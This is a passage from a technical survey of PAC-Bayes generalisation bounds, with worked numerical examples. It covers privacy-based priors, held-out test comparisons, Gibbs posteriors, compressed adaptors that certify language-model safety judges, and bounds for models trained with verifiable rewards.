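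If the prior came from a separate sample, the theorem would fail with some probability δ′. Privacy implies that, with the same sample, it fails with probability at most e^J·δ′ + δ/2, where J limits the "max-information" between the prior and the sample. Choosing δ′ = e^(−J)·δ/2 restores an overall failure probability of δ and adds J + ln 2 to the numerator of c. In the version that Rivasplata and colleagues generalise from work by Dziugaite and Roy in 2018,

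J = Nε²/2 + ε·√( (N/2)·ln(4/δ) ).

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, J is 2 nats at ε = 0.01, 65 nats at ε = 0.1 and over 5,000 nats at ε = 1. The last value adds 0.5 to c. The learner therefore needs strong privacy, and the noise this requires can make the prior less accurate.

Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, reduce the first term to Nε²/8 and replace ln(4/δ) with ln(2/δ). At ε = 0.1, J falls from 65 to 26 nats. The growth with Nε² cannot be avoided, so only the constant could be improved.

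Lampert and colleagues also cover the weaker forms of privacy used in deep learning, where training usually clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. One such form allows the e^ε limit to fail by a small additive probability. They prove that no finite limit on J follows if this allowance, multiplied by N, exceeds the share of δ reserved for it. In the example, the allowance must stay below 2.5 in a million. They obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with up to 13 million parameters, using priors trained by noisy gradient descent.

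### An easy problem that no fixed prior can handle

For some learnable problems, even the oracle prior leaves a large divergence. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran (2020) consider threshold rules on the whole numbers. The rule with threshold k labels every number up to k as negative and every larger number as positive. These rules are easy to learn. If some threshold is always right, fewer than 50 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any threshold fitting them all has a true loss below 1/4, however large the numbers are.

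Their theorem shows that for any learning method, sample size and number K, there is a data distribution on which some threshold is always right. For every prior, even one that depends on this distribution, there is a probability of at least 1/16 that the divergence exceeds K or the true loss exceeds 1/4. Fast-rate bounds have the same limitation because they contain the same divergence.

If the distribution of inputs is known before the learner chooses a method, a short list of well-spaced thresholds suffices, and a uniform prior over the list keeps the divergence small. No single distribution is therefore hard for every method, so Livni and Moran must construct a different distribution for each method.

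The proof uses Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure. Any large enough set of numbers contains a large subset on which the method's predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples, not their values. The hard distribution is uniform on this subset, with the true threshold in the middle. A method that learns must switch from negative to positive predictions somewhere, and on this subset it switches at one of the training examples, so the posterior reveals that example's value. There are a huge number of possible values, and no prior can give substantial weight to all of them.

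*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result beyond thresholds. If a method learns a class of rules and limits the divergence, even with a prior that depends on the data distribution, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who predicts examples one at a time, and it is infinite for thresholds on all whole numbers.

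Livni and Moran's theorem has little practical reach. The main caveat they give is that the required sample size may grow only as log* n, where n is the number of possible inputs and log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. For the 2^64 values of a 64-bit number, log* n is 5. A posterior concentrated on one threshold has a KL divergence of only 44 nats from a uniform prior over all 2^64 thresholds. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, McAllester's bound at λ = 1 is then 0.0095.

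The theorem also does not cover priors learned from part of the sample. A learner can choose a threshold from the first half of the data, put all the prior and posterior weight on it, and evaluate the bound on the second half with a divergence of zero.

### Conditioning the prior on a second sample

In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021), Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid the negative result without splitting the sample. They imagine a second sample of N examples, called a ghost sample, and pair each of its examples with one from the training sample. The prior may depend on all 2N examples, but not on which member of each pair belongs to the training sample. Jean-Yves Audibert and Catoni had used such priors before, and the new proof adds fast rates.

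Once the pairs are known, N fair coin flips determine the training sample. The prior is fixed before these flips and is therefore independent of them, which is enough for a PAC-Bayes argument. For thresholds, the prior needs to cover only the positions marked by the 2N examples, so a suitable learner has a divergence of at most ln(2N). With N = 10,000 this is 9.9 nats, however many whole numbers are possible.

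The same argument covers every class with a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in all possible ways. Grünwald and colleagues construct a learner that minimises the training loss and whose divergence is at most d·ln(2N). This limit holds for every pair of samples, so nobody has to collect the ghost sample.

But the constants are large. When some rule is always right and the learner finds a rule with no training errors, their formula limits the average true loss to about 29 times the divergence divided by N. For thresholds with 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.029, three times the certificate from the even prior over 64-bit numbers. In the version for a single sample at δ = 0.05, one term that does not involve the divergence exceeds 1 until N reaches about 270,000.

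## Computing a certificate and comparing it with a held-out test

A certificate is the number that a bound gives for one trained predictor and one sample. For most neural networks, nobody can calculate L̂(Q) exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many rules. The learner has to estimate it from a finite number of rules drawn from Q, and the certificate must allow for the estimation error.

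### The procedure

For losses between 0 and 1, the steps are as follows.

1. Fix the prior P, a grid of k values for λ, and two failure probabilities: δ for the theorem and δ′ for the estimate of the training loss. None of them may depend on the N examples in the bound.
2. Train the posterior Q by any method.
3. Draw m rules from Q, compute each rule's average loss on the N examples, and average the m results. Call this average L̃.
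4. Replace L̃ with an upper limit on L̂(Q) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ′.
5. Compute KL(Q‖P).
6. Evaluate the bound at every λ on the grid, with ln(k/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and report the smallest value.

For the fourth step, *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* uses a result of John Langford and Rich Caruana:

L̂(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( L̃, ln(2/δ′)/m ).

This is the same inverse as in the binary KL bound, with drawn rules in place of examples. The final certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ over the draws of the sample and the rules. Drawing more rules makes the limit tighter and requires only more computing time.

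For some posteriors, such as a linear classifier with Gaussian noise on its weights, the learner can calculate L̂(Q) directly instead of estimating it, and can skip the third and fourth steps.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A learner has 20,000 labelled images and trains a first network on half of them. The prior is a Gaussian centred on that network's weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for every weight. The learner then continues training on all 20,000 images, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the final weights with the same standard deviation. The bound uses only the 10,000 images that the first network was not trained on, so N = 10,000. The grid for λ is 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with δ = 0.04 and δ′ = 0.01.

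The two centres are 1.4 apart. Because the variances are equal, the divergence is 1.4²/(2 × 0.1²) = 98 nats, however many weights the network has.

The learner draws 10,000 networks from the posterior, and their average error rate on the 10,000 images is 3.0%. Since ln(2/0.01)/10,000 is 0.00053, the upper limit on the training loss is kl⁻¹(0.030, 0.00053) = 0.0359. The complexity term is (98 + ln(6/0.04))/10,000 = 0.0103. At λ = 2 the bound is

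(0.0359 + 2 × 0.0103)/0.75 = 0.0753,

and the other values of λ give larger numbers. The learner can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the randomised predictor errs on at most 7.5% of new images. Catoni's formula on the same grid lowers this to 6.9%, and the binary KL bound gives 7.0%.

If the learner had known that the training loss was exactly 3.0%, McAllester's formula would have given 6.7%. With only 1,000 drawn networks, the upper limit on the training loss would be 5.1% and the certificate 9.5%. The correction is this large because it treats each network's error rate like a coin flip, although networks from a narrow posterior all have similar error rates. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a tighter limit when the error rates are similar. If the 10,000 error rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the limit on the training loss is 3.14% instead of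 3.59%.

Another remedy is to draw a fresh network for each prediction. The errors are then independent, so a million predictions with a 3.0% error rate are enough to bound the training loss by 3.06%. The original estimate took 100 million predictions. However, each prediction is slower, because hardware runs much faster when many images share the same weights.

### Single draws and votes

The certificate covers a predictor that draws a new network for every image, which few people would deploy. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where answers that varied at random for the same patient would erode trust and violate medical protocols.

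One option is to draw a single network h and keep it. As in Alquier's bound for this case, ln(Q(h)/P(h)) then replaces the KL divergence in McAllester's formula. In the invented example, this logarithm has a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 14, so it lies between 75 and 121 in nine draws out of ten. The learner can compute the training loss of one network exactly, so the theorem can use the whole failure probability of 0.05. For a network with a training error of 3.0%, the certificate is 6.7% if the logarithm is 98 and 7.3% if it is 121. However, the learner must keep the first draw rather than redraw until a good network turns up.

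If the networks vote instead, the vote's error rate is at most twice that of the randomised predictor. In the example this gives 15.1%, which is probably far too pessimistic. Leblanc and Germain show where the slack comes from. For any fixed rule h, let a₁ be the average loss of the randomised predictor on inputs where h is wrong, and a₀ its average loss where h is right. Then

L(Q) = a₁·L(h) + a₀·(1 − L(h)), so L(h) = (L(Q) − a₀)/(a₁ − a₀).

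When a vote is wrong, at least half of the weight is on wrong answers, so a₁ is at least 1/2. Setting a₁ = 1/2 and a₀ = 0 gives the factor of 2. With three equally weighted classifiers, at least two must be wrong for the vote to be wrong, so a₁ is at least 2/3 and the factor falls to 1.5. If the learner knew that a₁ was 0.8 and a₀ was 0.02, the certificate for the vote would be 7.1%.

These two quantities depend on the data distribution, so the learner has to bound them too. Leblanc and Germain do this with two more PAC-Bayes bounds, but only for a rule h fixed before the sample is drawn. The bound on a₁ uses only the examples that h gets wrong, which are few if h is good. For votes chosen after seeing the data, they derive lower limits on a₁ and a₀ that hold with certainty. The resulting certificates were consistently tighter than those of popular alternatives, by up to a factor of 2, though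 the classifier was sometimes less accurate.

The factor of 2 is no help for a difference between error rates. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) raises this problem for fairness measures that compare groups of people. If the randomised predictor has a 10% error rate in each of two groups, the difference is zero, but the vote could have an error rate of 0% in one group and 20% in the other.

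### The network at the centre of the posterior

Most users would rather deploy the network at the centre of the posterior, which is the one they trained. If the loss is a convex function of the weights, the bound also holds for this network, because by Jensen's inequality the loss at the average weights is at most the average loss. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so bounding the loss of the central network requires a different argument.

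Older arguments use margins to bound the true error rate of the central network. The margin of an example is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means an error. Suppose the noise in the posterior changes every score by less than γ/4, and therefore every margin by less than γ/2. If the central network errs on a new input, its noisy copies have margins below γ/2 on that input. A PAC-Bayes bound on the noisy copies that counts margins below γ/2 as errors therefore also bounds the central network's true error rate. If a noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the central network has a margin below γ on it. The training loss therefore counts every example with a margin below γ as an error, including examples that the central network classifies correctly.

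Gaussian noise occasionally changes a score by more than any fixed amount. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, account for this with an extra term. Leaving out some constants, their bound is

true error rate ≤ margin loss at γ + KL(Q‖P)/(2N) + c₀·exp( −min(c₂γ², c₁γ) ),

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponential term does not shrink as the sample grows. Networks with ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks, also need an additional margin that depends on the size of the weights. Banerjee and colleagues did not try to make the bound numerically tight. In their experiments it fell with more training data and rose when they replaced more of the labels with random ones, as a useful measure of generalisation should.

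Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, avoid margins. Let w be the centre of the posterior. They start from a bound on L(Q) that consists of the training loss plus a penalty, and show that it becomes a bound on L(w) if one replaces L̂(Q) with L̂(w) and adds exactly

Ω = ( L(w) − L(Q) ) − ( L̂(w) − L̂(Q) ).

Each bracket is the change in loss when the noise is removed. If this change is the same on new data as on the training data, Ω is zero and the randomised predictor's penalty also applies to the central network.

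Ω contains true losses, so the learner cannot compute it. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound it for all posterior centres within a distance R of the origin. They assume that the posterior is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ and that the loss and the network's outputs change smoothly. Their bound has one term proportional to Rσ/√N and another proportional to σ²/√N. The first term also depends on how steeply and how sharply the network's outputs vary around the centre on the training data.

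Unlike the exponential term in the margin bound, both parts vanish as N grows, but only at the slow rate. A fast-rate bound for the randomised predictor therefore becomes a slow-rate bound for the central network. Reducing the noise makes Ω easier to control but raises the KL divergence. In the invented example, halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise it from 98 to 392 nats. The smoothness assumption also excludes the error rate, which jumps whenever a prediction changes, so the result applies only to smooth losses such as those used in training.

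### Compressed networks and surrogates

If a posterior puts all its probability on one rule, the randomised predictor is that rule, so the bound needs no conversion. The rule must have positive prior probability, so the learner rounds the network's weights and encodes them as a string of bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* uses this approach, so its certificates cover the judge that people deploy. It trains a small set of additional weights, called an adaptor, on top of a fixed language model, and only the adaptor counts towards the complexity. An adaptor that compresses to 80 bits takes 91 bits, or 63 nats, once the code also records its own length. Choosing among K training configurations after seeing the data adds log₂ K bits, rounded up.

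With 63 nats, 10,000 examples, a training error of 3% and δ = 0.05, the Occam version of the binary KL bound is 5.4%. The PAC-Bayes version is 5.5%, because it contains the term ln(2√N) even when the posterior is a single rule, a mismatch that Foong and colleagues point out. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) calls the Occam bound the tightest bound that uses the same data for training and certification, and cites Langford's proof that nobody can improve it without further information. A learner who ends up with a single encoded rule should therefore use the Occam bound, though the gain is small.

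The certificate covers the compressed network, not the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, criticise most of the useful bounds for neural networks for this reason. Researchers add noise to a network, round it or compress it until a bound applies, but they usually can't control how far the modified network's behaviour departs from the original's. A tight bound on the modified network therefore gives little information about the original.

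Than and Phan propose a bound for unmodified networks that divides the input space into regions. They report a certificate of 30% for a large image classifier with a validation error of 20%. However, their theorem cannot be true as stated. It lets the network depend on the sample in any way, but the gap between the training loss and the bound depends only on how many examples fall into each region. For a million examples spread evenly over 100 regions, with a failure probability of 5% and their free parameter γ set to 1.1, the gap is about 0.27. A lookup table that is right on every training example and wrong on every other input has a training loss of 0 and a true loss of 1, so it violates the bound on every sample.

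Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, answer the complaint by certifying a second, simpler model, called a surrogate. The deployed network f can be wrong only where the surrogate h is wrong or where the two disagree, so

L(f) ≤ L(h) + Pr(f and h disagree).

A PAC-Bayes bound, or any other, limits the first term. To limit the second, the learner counts how often the two models disagree on fresh inputs, which need no labels. These inputs must come from the same distribution as the training data, and in the basic version neither model may have been trained on them.

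The sum can be much larger than the surrogate's own certificate. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a test error of 5.8%, the PAC-Bayes surrogate's certificate was 14.0% and the deployed network's was 28.1%. An accurate network disagrees with its surrogate mostly where the surrogate is wrong, so the sum counts most of the surrogate's mistakes twice. Bazinet and colleagues obtained their best certificate, 17.4%, by training a surrogate on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest, so an ordinary held-out test on the surrogate did better than the PAC-Bayes bound.

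### The held-out alternative

A held-out test needs no prior or divergence. The learner sets aside M labelled examples, trains a rule on the others and counts its mistakes on those M. If there are k mistakes, the binomial tail bound is the largest error rate p at which the chance of k or fewer mistakes is at least δ. No method that uses only k and M can give a generally smaller bound. The Chernoff test-set bound, kl⁻¹(k/M, ln(1/δ)/M), is a little looser but also covers other losses between 0 and 1.

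In the invented example, the learner could have stopped after training the first network and tested it on the second 10,000 images. If that network makes 400 mistakes, the binomial bound is 4.3% and the Chernoff bound is 4.5%, with δ = 0.05. Both bounds apply to a single ordinary network and use the same labelled images as the PAC-Bayes certificate of 7.5%. Further training lowered the error rate on those images from 4.0% to 3.0%, but it also added 98 nats of divergence, which raised the certificate by more than the lower error rate reduced it.

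If the posterior equals the prior, the learner has not trained on the second 10,000 images, and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes a test-set bound. It is still slightly looser than the others because its logarithmic term remains. For a randomised predictor with a 4.0% error rate on those images, the binary KL bound is 4.8%.

García-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from a train-test split. They add that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method becomes equivalent to such a split, but with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. Foong and colleagues note that Langford also found that held-out tests gave tighter bounds on much smaller data sets, with about 145 examples.

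### A contest with 30 examples

A held-out test should be weakest when data are scarce, because every example set aside for testing is one fewer to learn from. Foong and colleagues examined this case on artificial tasks with 30 or 60 examples each. They generated each task by drawing a random smooth curve over the interval from −2 to 2. Each input is a point in the interval, labelled by whether the curve is positive or negative there.

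They wanted to know how tight the bounds could be in principle, so they optimised nearly everything. They trained neural networks on 80,000 generated tasks to turn a data set into a Gaussian prior and posterior with the lowest possible average bound. For one version of the bound, they also trained the convex function that compares the training loss with the true loss. They trained a separate learner on the same tasks only to achieve a low error on held-out examples. They then averaged each bound over 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1.

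When 40% of each data set was used to choose the prior, two PAC-Bayes bounds, Catoni's and the one with the learned function, were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound was at any split between training and testing. But the binomial bound, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest.

The two test-set bounds can differ a lot when the test set is small. With 18 test examples and no mistakes, both give 12%. With one mistake, the binomial bound is 19.9% and the Chernoff bound is 24.4%. PAC-Bayes is at a disadvantage here because its standard proof cannot recover the binomial bound. Foong and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a PAC-Bayes bound that recovers it when the posterior equals the prior.

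The held-out test gave the best guarantee when the learner trained on 40% of the examples, but that learner's true error rate was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes learner. It had learned from only 12 of the 30 examples, while the PAC-Bayes posterior had used all 30. A user who must promise a low error rate would choose the held-out test, while a user who wants few errors would choose the PAC-Bayes predictor, whose certificate is only somewhat looser.

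The tuning on related tasks favours PAC-Bayes, and the study covers only one-dimensional inputs and Gaussian distributions. Foong and colleagues compared several splits without correcting for the choice among them, but they did this for both kinds of bound, so the comparison between the bounds is still fair.

### What PAC-Bayes offers in return

The main practical advantage of a PAC-Bayes certificate is that it needs no held-out data, so the learner can train on every labelled example. This matters when labels are scarce. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* certifies its judges without a validation set because setting aside labelled safety data can leave too few examples for training. A very small test set also gives a loose bound. With 20 test examples and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate is 13.9% even if the predictor gets every example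 right.

Being able to compare many posteriors without a correction is less of an advantage, because the correction a held-out test needs is usually small. If the learner in the invented example tested 100 networks on the second 10,000 images and kept the best, which made 400 mistakes, the correction would raise the Chernoff bound only from 4.5% to 4.8%.

A more distinctive advantage of the bound is that it can guide training. It converts each nat of divergence into an equivalent amount of training loss, so the learner can minimise the bound directly. A held-out test can only evaluate a network after training, because training on the test data would invalidate the test.

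A test-set bound depends only on the number of mistakes and the size of the test set, so it is the same for two networks with equal scores, however they were trained. A PAC-Bayes certificate also depends on how far training moved the posterior from the prior, or on how many bits the trained weights need. Researchers can change the architecture, the training method or the amount of noise and see which changes reduce that distance or number of bits. Many keep working on these bounds for this reason, even when a held-out test would give a smaller bound.

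## How tight the bounds are on neural networks and language models

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed some of the first useful certificates for neural networks, using networks that distinguished the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted its mean and variances to minimise a bound, which gave certificates between 16% and 22%. These were loose, since the noisy networks' test error was below 4%. But they were far below the 50% error expected from guessing, even though the networks had many more weights than there were training images. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later improved the method with other training objectives and with priors learned from part of the data.

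### What Gaussian posteriors cost

Both groups used Gaussian posteriors with independent noise on each weight. For a fixed λ the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior, which is usually too hard to compute. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, approximated it to find out how much the Gaussian shape loosens the bound. Their method draws weight vectors by simulating a particle moving over the loss surface. It is slow, so they used small networks with 15,742 to 118,282 weights, and a prior centred on random weights.

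The samples give the training loss directly, but the divergence also requires the normalising constant Z_λ. They obtained it from the identity

−ln Z_λ = ∫₀¹ E_β[ N·L̂(h)/λ ] dβ,

where E_β averages over a Gibbs distribution whose exponent is multiplied by β. At β = 0 this distribution is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the Gibbs posterior. They sampled at a series of values of β and added up the results.

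The table gives their results for all 60,000 MNIST images, first for telling odd digits from even ones and then for naming the digit. The last column is 2(L̂ + c′), which is McAllester's bound at λ = 1 with the extra term ln(2√N).

| Task and posterior | Training error | Test error | Divergence per example | Binary KL bound | Bound at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Gaussian | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.011 | 0.164 | 0.245 |
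| Odd or even, Gibbs | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.108 | 0.144 |
| Ten digits, Gaussian | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.207 | 0.298 |
| Ten digits, Gibbs | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.238 |

The Gaussian posteriors stayed too close to the prior. On the odd-or-even task, the Gibbs posterior diverged from the prior almost twice as much as the Gaussian one did. This added 0.009 nats per example but lowered the training error by 0.056.

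The Gibbs figures are estimates, because nobody can fully verify that such a sampler has converged. Ujváry and colleagues also approximate the integral with the trapezium rule, and their proof that this rule never underestimates the integral contains a sign error. One check suggests the estimates are too high, though. At λ = 1, the Gibbs posterior must give the smallest possible bound for the clipped cross-entropy loss, which they used to define that posterior. Their estimate of this bound was larger than the Gaussian bound in three of six settings, so they suspect they overestimated the divergence.

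A better posterior removes only part of the looseness. On the ten-digit task, the certificate is still 17.6% when the test error is 6.9%, mainly because the posterior is about 2,000 nats away from a prior centred on random weights. A pre-trained language model is a much better starting point because it can already do most of the task.

### Priors made from code lengths

If the pre-trained model is fixed before the sample arrives, the prior needs to cover only the changes that further training makes to it. The learner can build this prior from a code that gives each possible change its own string of bits, where no string is the beginning of another. If a fair coin produces bits one at a time, it produces a given string of K bits with probability 2^(−K). At most one of the strings can match the start of the coin's output, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality.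 The learner can therefore set P(h) = 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length of the string for the change that produces rule h. For a posterior on a single rule, the divergence is then K(h)·ln 2, so each bit adds 0.693 nats.

When there are no training errors, the binary KL bound without its confidence terms is

1 − e^(−K·ln 2/N) = 1 − 2^(−K/N).

When the code length is one bit per training example, the bound is 1/2, no better than guessing between two classes. A useful bound therefore needs a much shorter code.

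The ideal code would give each rule the length of the shortest program that produces it, which corresponds to the Solomonoff prior. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, but the length of any actual code is an upper limit on them and gives a valid, slightly looser bound on the loss.

The decoder may contain anything that does not depend on the sample, such as the pre-trained model, the decompression program and a fixed set of random matrices. The code must contain everything else needed to rebuild the trained model. The pre-trained model may contain a lot of information about the task, as long as its training data did not include the sample.

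### An adaptor of 80 bits

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, by Tom Lamb, Philip Torr and Tim Rudner, uses such codes to certify safety judges, language models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The adaptors come from a family of increasingly compact methods. LoRA, the standard one, adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each weight matrix. LoRA-XS trains only a small square matrix between factors computed from the original weights. TinyLoRA replaces that square matrix with a few trainable numbers, each multiplying a fixed random matrix.

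With so few trainable numbers, the information needed to decode them takes up most of the bits. A judge with 32 layers can have one trainable number per layer, rounded to 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. If each layer also stores a 16-bit scale for converting the rounded number back, the scales add another 512 bits. The new variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 to 80 bits.

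The code must also record its own length. Lamb and colleagues use the Elias δ code for this, which takes

⌊log₂ L⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1

bits for a string of L bits. For L = 80 that is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, so the whole code has 91 bits, or 63.1 nats. A real certificate also includes a few bits for the random seed, the compression method and the chosen configuration, which this example leaves out.

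With N = 792 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) adds 3.0 nats and the bound's logarithmic term, ln(2 + √(2N)), adds 3.7. The complexity term is therefore 69.8/792 = 0.088. The first row of the table assumes a training loss of 0.05, and the other rows change the loss and the sample size.

| Examples | Training loss | c | Square-root bound | McAllester's form, best λ | Binary KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
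| 792 | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.260 | 0.267 | 0.194 |
| 792 | 0.15 | 0.088 | 0.360 | 0.423 | 0.335 |
| 300,567 | 0.15 | 0.00024 | 0.161 | 0.159 | 0.158 |

The choice of bound matters a lot with 792 examples but hardly at all with 300,567. In the smaller sample, increasing the training loss by 0.10 raises the binary KL bound by 0.14, because a higher error rate also makes the error count vary more.

The 80-bit code could be 13 bits shorter. It uses 64 bits for 32 numbers rounded to 2 bits each, but each number takes only the values −1, 0 and 1 in this scheme, so 51 bits are enough. The shorter code would lower the first binary KL bound from 0.194 to 0.181.

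### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues adapted five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from the Qwen3Guard family, and used four datasets. Egida contains prompts designed to bypass models' safety training, with responses from ten open models. OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts, while Aegis and BeaverTails contain prompts with responses. The next table gives the lowest and highest error rates and certificates among the five judges, with δ = 0.05.

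| Dataset | Examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-XS | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.961–0.996 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.885–0.965 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.315–0.397 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.213–0.243 | 0.169–0.226 |

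Ordinary LoRA has the lowest test errors, but its bound is vacuous in every case. On BeaverTails its adaptors take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The smallest takes about 2.7 bits per example, so the bound would be about 85% even if the judge made no training errors. LoRA-XS adaptors take a few thousand bits, which is few enough for a non-vacuous bound on the two large datasets but not on the two small ones.

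LoRA-GT has the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of the five judges, four datasets and two loss functions. The size of the underlying judge affects the certificate much less than the length of the adaptor's code does. On BeaverTails, for example, the Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters both have a certificate of 0.174.

The second loss function is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the label, which is 0 or 1. The LoRA-GT certificates for it range from 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails and from 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida. Lamb and colleagues count all of these as non-vacuous because they are below 1. But a judge that always answers "50%" has a Brier loss of 0.25, so the Egida certificates don't guarantee that the trained judge is better than this trivial one.

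The starting point matters for the error rates too. An unadapted judge needs no code, so if it got about 32% of the 792 examples wrong, its certificate would be 0.360, the best Egida value in the table. The adapted judge therefore has the better certificate only if the original judge made more errors than that.

### Code length against training loss

Rounding an adaptor more coarsely shortens its code but usually increases its errors, and the best compromise depends on the sample size. For the adaptor with 32 numbers, moving from 4 bits per number to 2 shortens the full code from 158 to 91 bits. If the training loss was 0.15 at 4 bits, the shorter code gives a smaller binary KL bound with 792 examples as long as the loss rises by less than about 5 percentage points. With 300,567 examples, the loss must rise by less than about 0.2 percentage points.

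In the experiments, rounding LoRA-GT adaptors to 2 bits raised the training error by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for 4 bits. The average certificate was still better at 2 bits on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, though it was better at 4 bits on Aegis and BeaverTails.

The judge with the lowest certificate often does not have the lowest test error. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard model on Egida, choosing the LoRA-GT configuration by its certificate gave a certificate of 0.394 and a test error of 20.4%. Choosing it by its errors on a held-out tenth of the data gave a looser certificate, 0.568, but a lower test error, 16.8%. With so few examples, minimising the certificate favours codes that are too short for good predictions. On BeaverTails the two methods gave almost the same result.

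Averaged over the experiments, the square-root bounds were about 0.015 looser than the binary KL bound, and McAllester's form with its best λ was about 0.069 looser. McAllester's form came last because it is tighter than the square-root bound only when the square-root bound is below 1/4. On Egida and OpenAI Moderation, every error-rate certificate was above 1/4 even with the tightest bound. On BeaverTails, McAllester's form should be tighter than the square-root bound, as in the last row of the 80-bit example.

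Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with bounds from held-out tests. The held-out bounds were tighter once the tests used about 10% of the data on the two small datasets, or about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within 0.03 of each other. For Egida, 10% is only about 80 examples, so the certificate helps mainly when a developer cannot hold out even that many.

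### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a judge, which gives one answer, many language models generate long texts by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify a lower limit on the accuracy of such models on new tasks. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on generated code, and rewards the model for correct ones.

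Random answers complicate the proof because their distribution depends on the trained model. Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. A model gives each possible next token a score. Adding independent Gumbel noise to every score and taking the highest total selects each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer then depends only on the prompt, the noise and the model, and the noise has the same distribution for every model, so the usual argument for a fixed rule applies.

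With N prompts, n answers to each and a code of K bits, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the set satisfies

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n)·√( (K·ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2N ).

This is the square-root bound with an extra factor for the random answers. With 64 answers per prompt, the factor is 1.125. Scoring only 4,096 randomly chosen prompts saves computation but subtracts a further 2.2 percentage points and changes ln(2/δ) to ln(3/δ).

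To get a short code, they first train a large LoRA adaptor on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They then use this "teacher" to train a "student", which has a TinyLoRA adaptor of 3,984 numbers. The teacher gives feedback on every token the student generates. They round the student's numbers to five levels and compress them with an arithmetic code, which uses few bits for common values. The bound does not depend on how training reached the final model, so the teacher's long code does not count.

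The last column of the table follows from putting their code lengths into the formula with δ = 0.05.

| Domain | Prompts | Code length (bits) | Bits per prompt | Gap below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.017 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.007 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.008 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.003 | 6.0 points |

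These gaps agree with the 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. They are measured from the student's accuracy, which is 84 to 97% of the teacher's. The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy, which is more informative than a guarantee of beating random guessing because it shows that the training taught the model something that carries over to new tasks. Training the small adaptor directly with reinforcement learning, without the teacher, gave guaranteed accuracies about 15 points lower on average. A rank-1 LoRA adaptor on the same model gave vacuous bounds.

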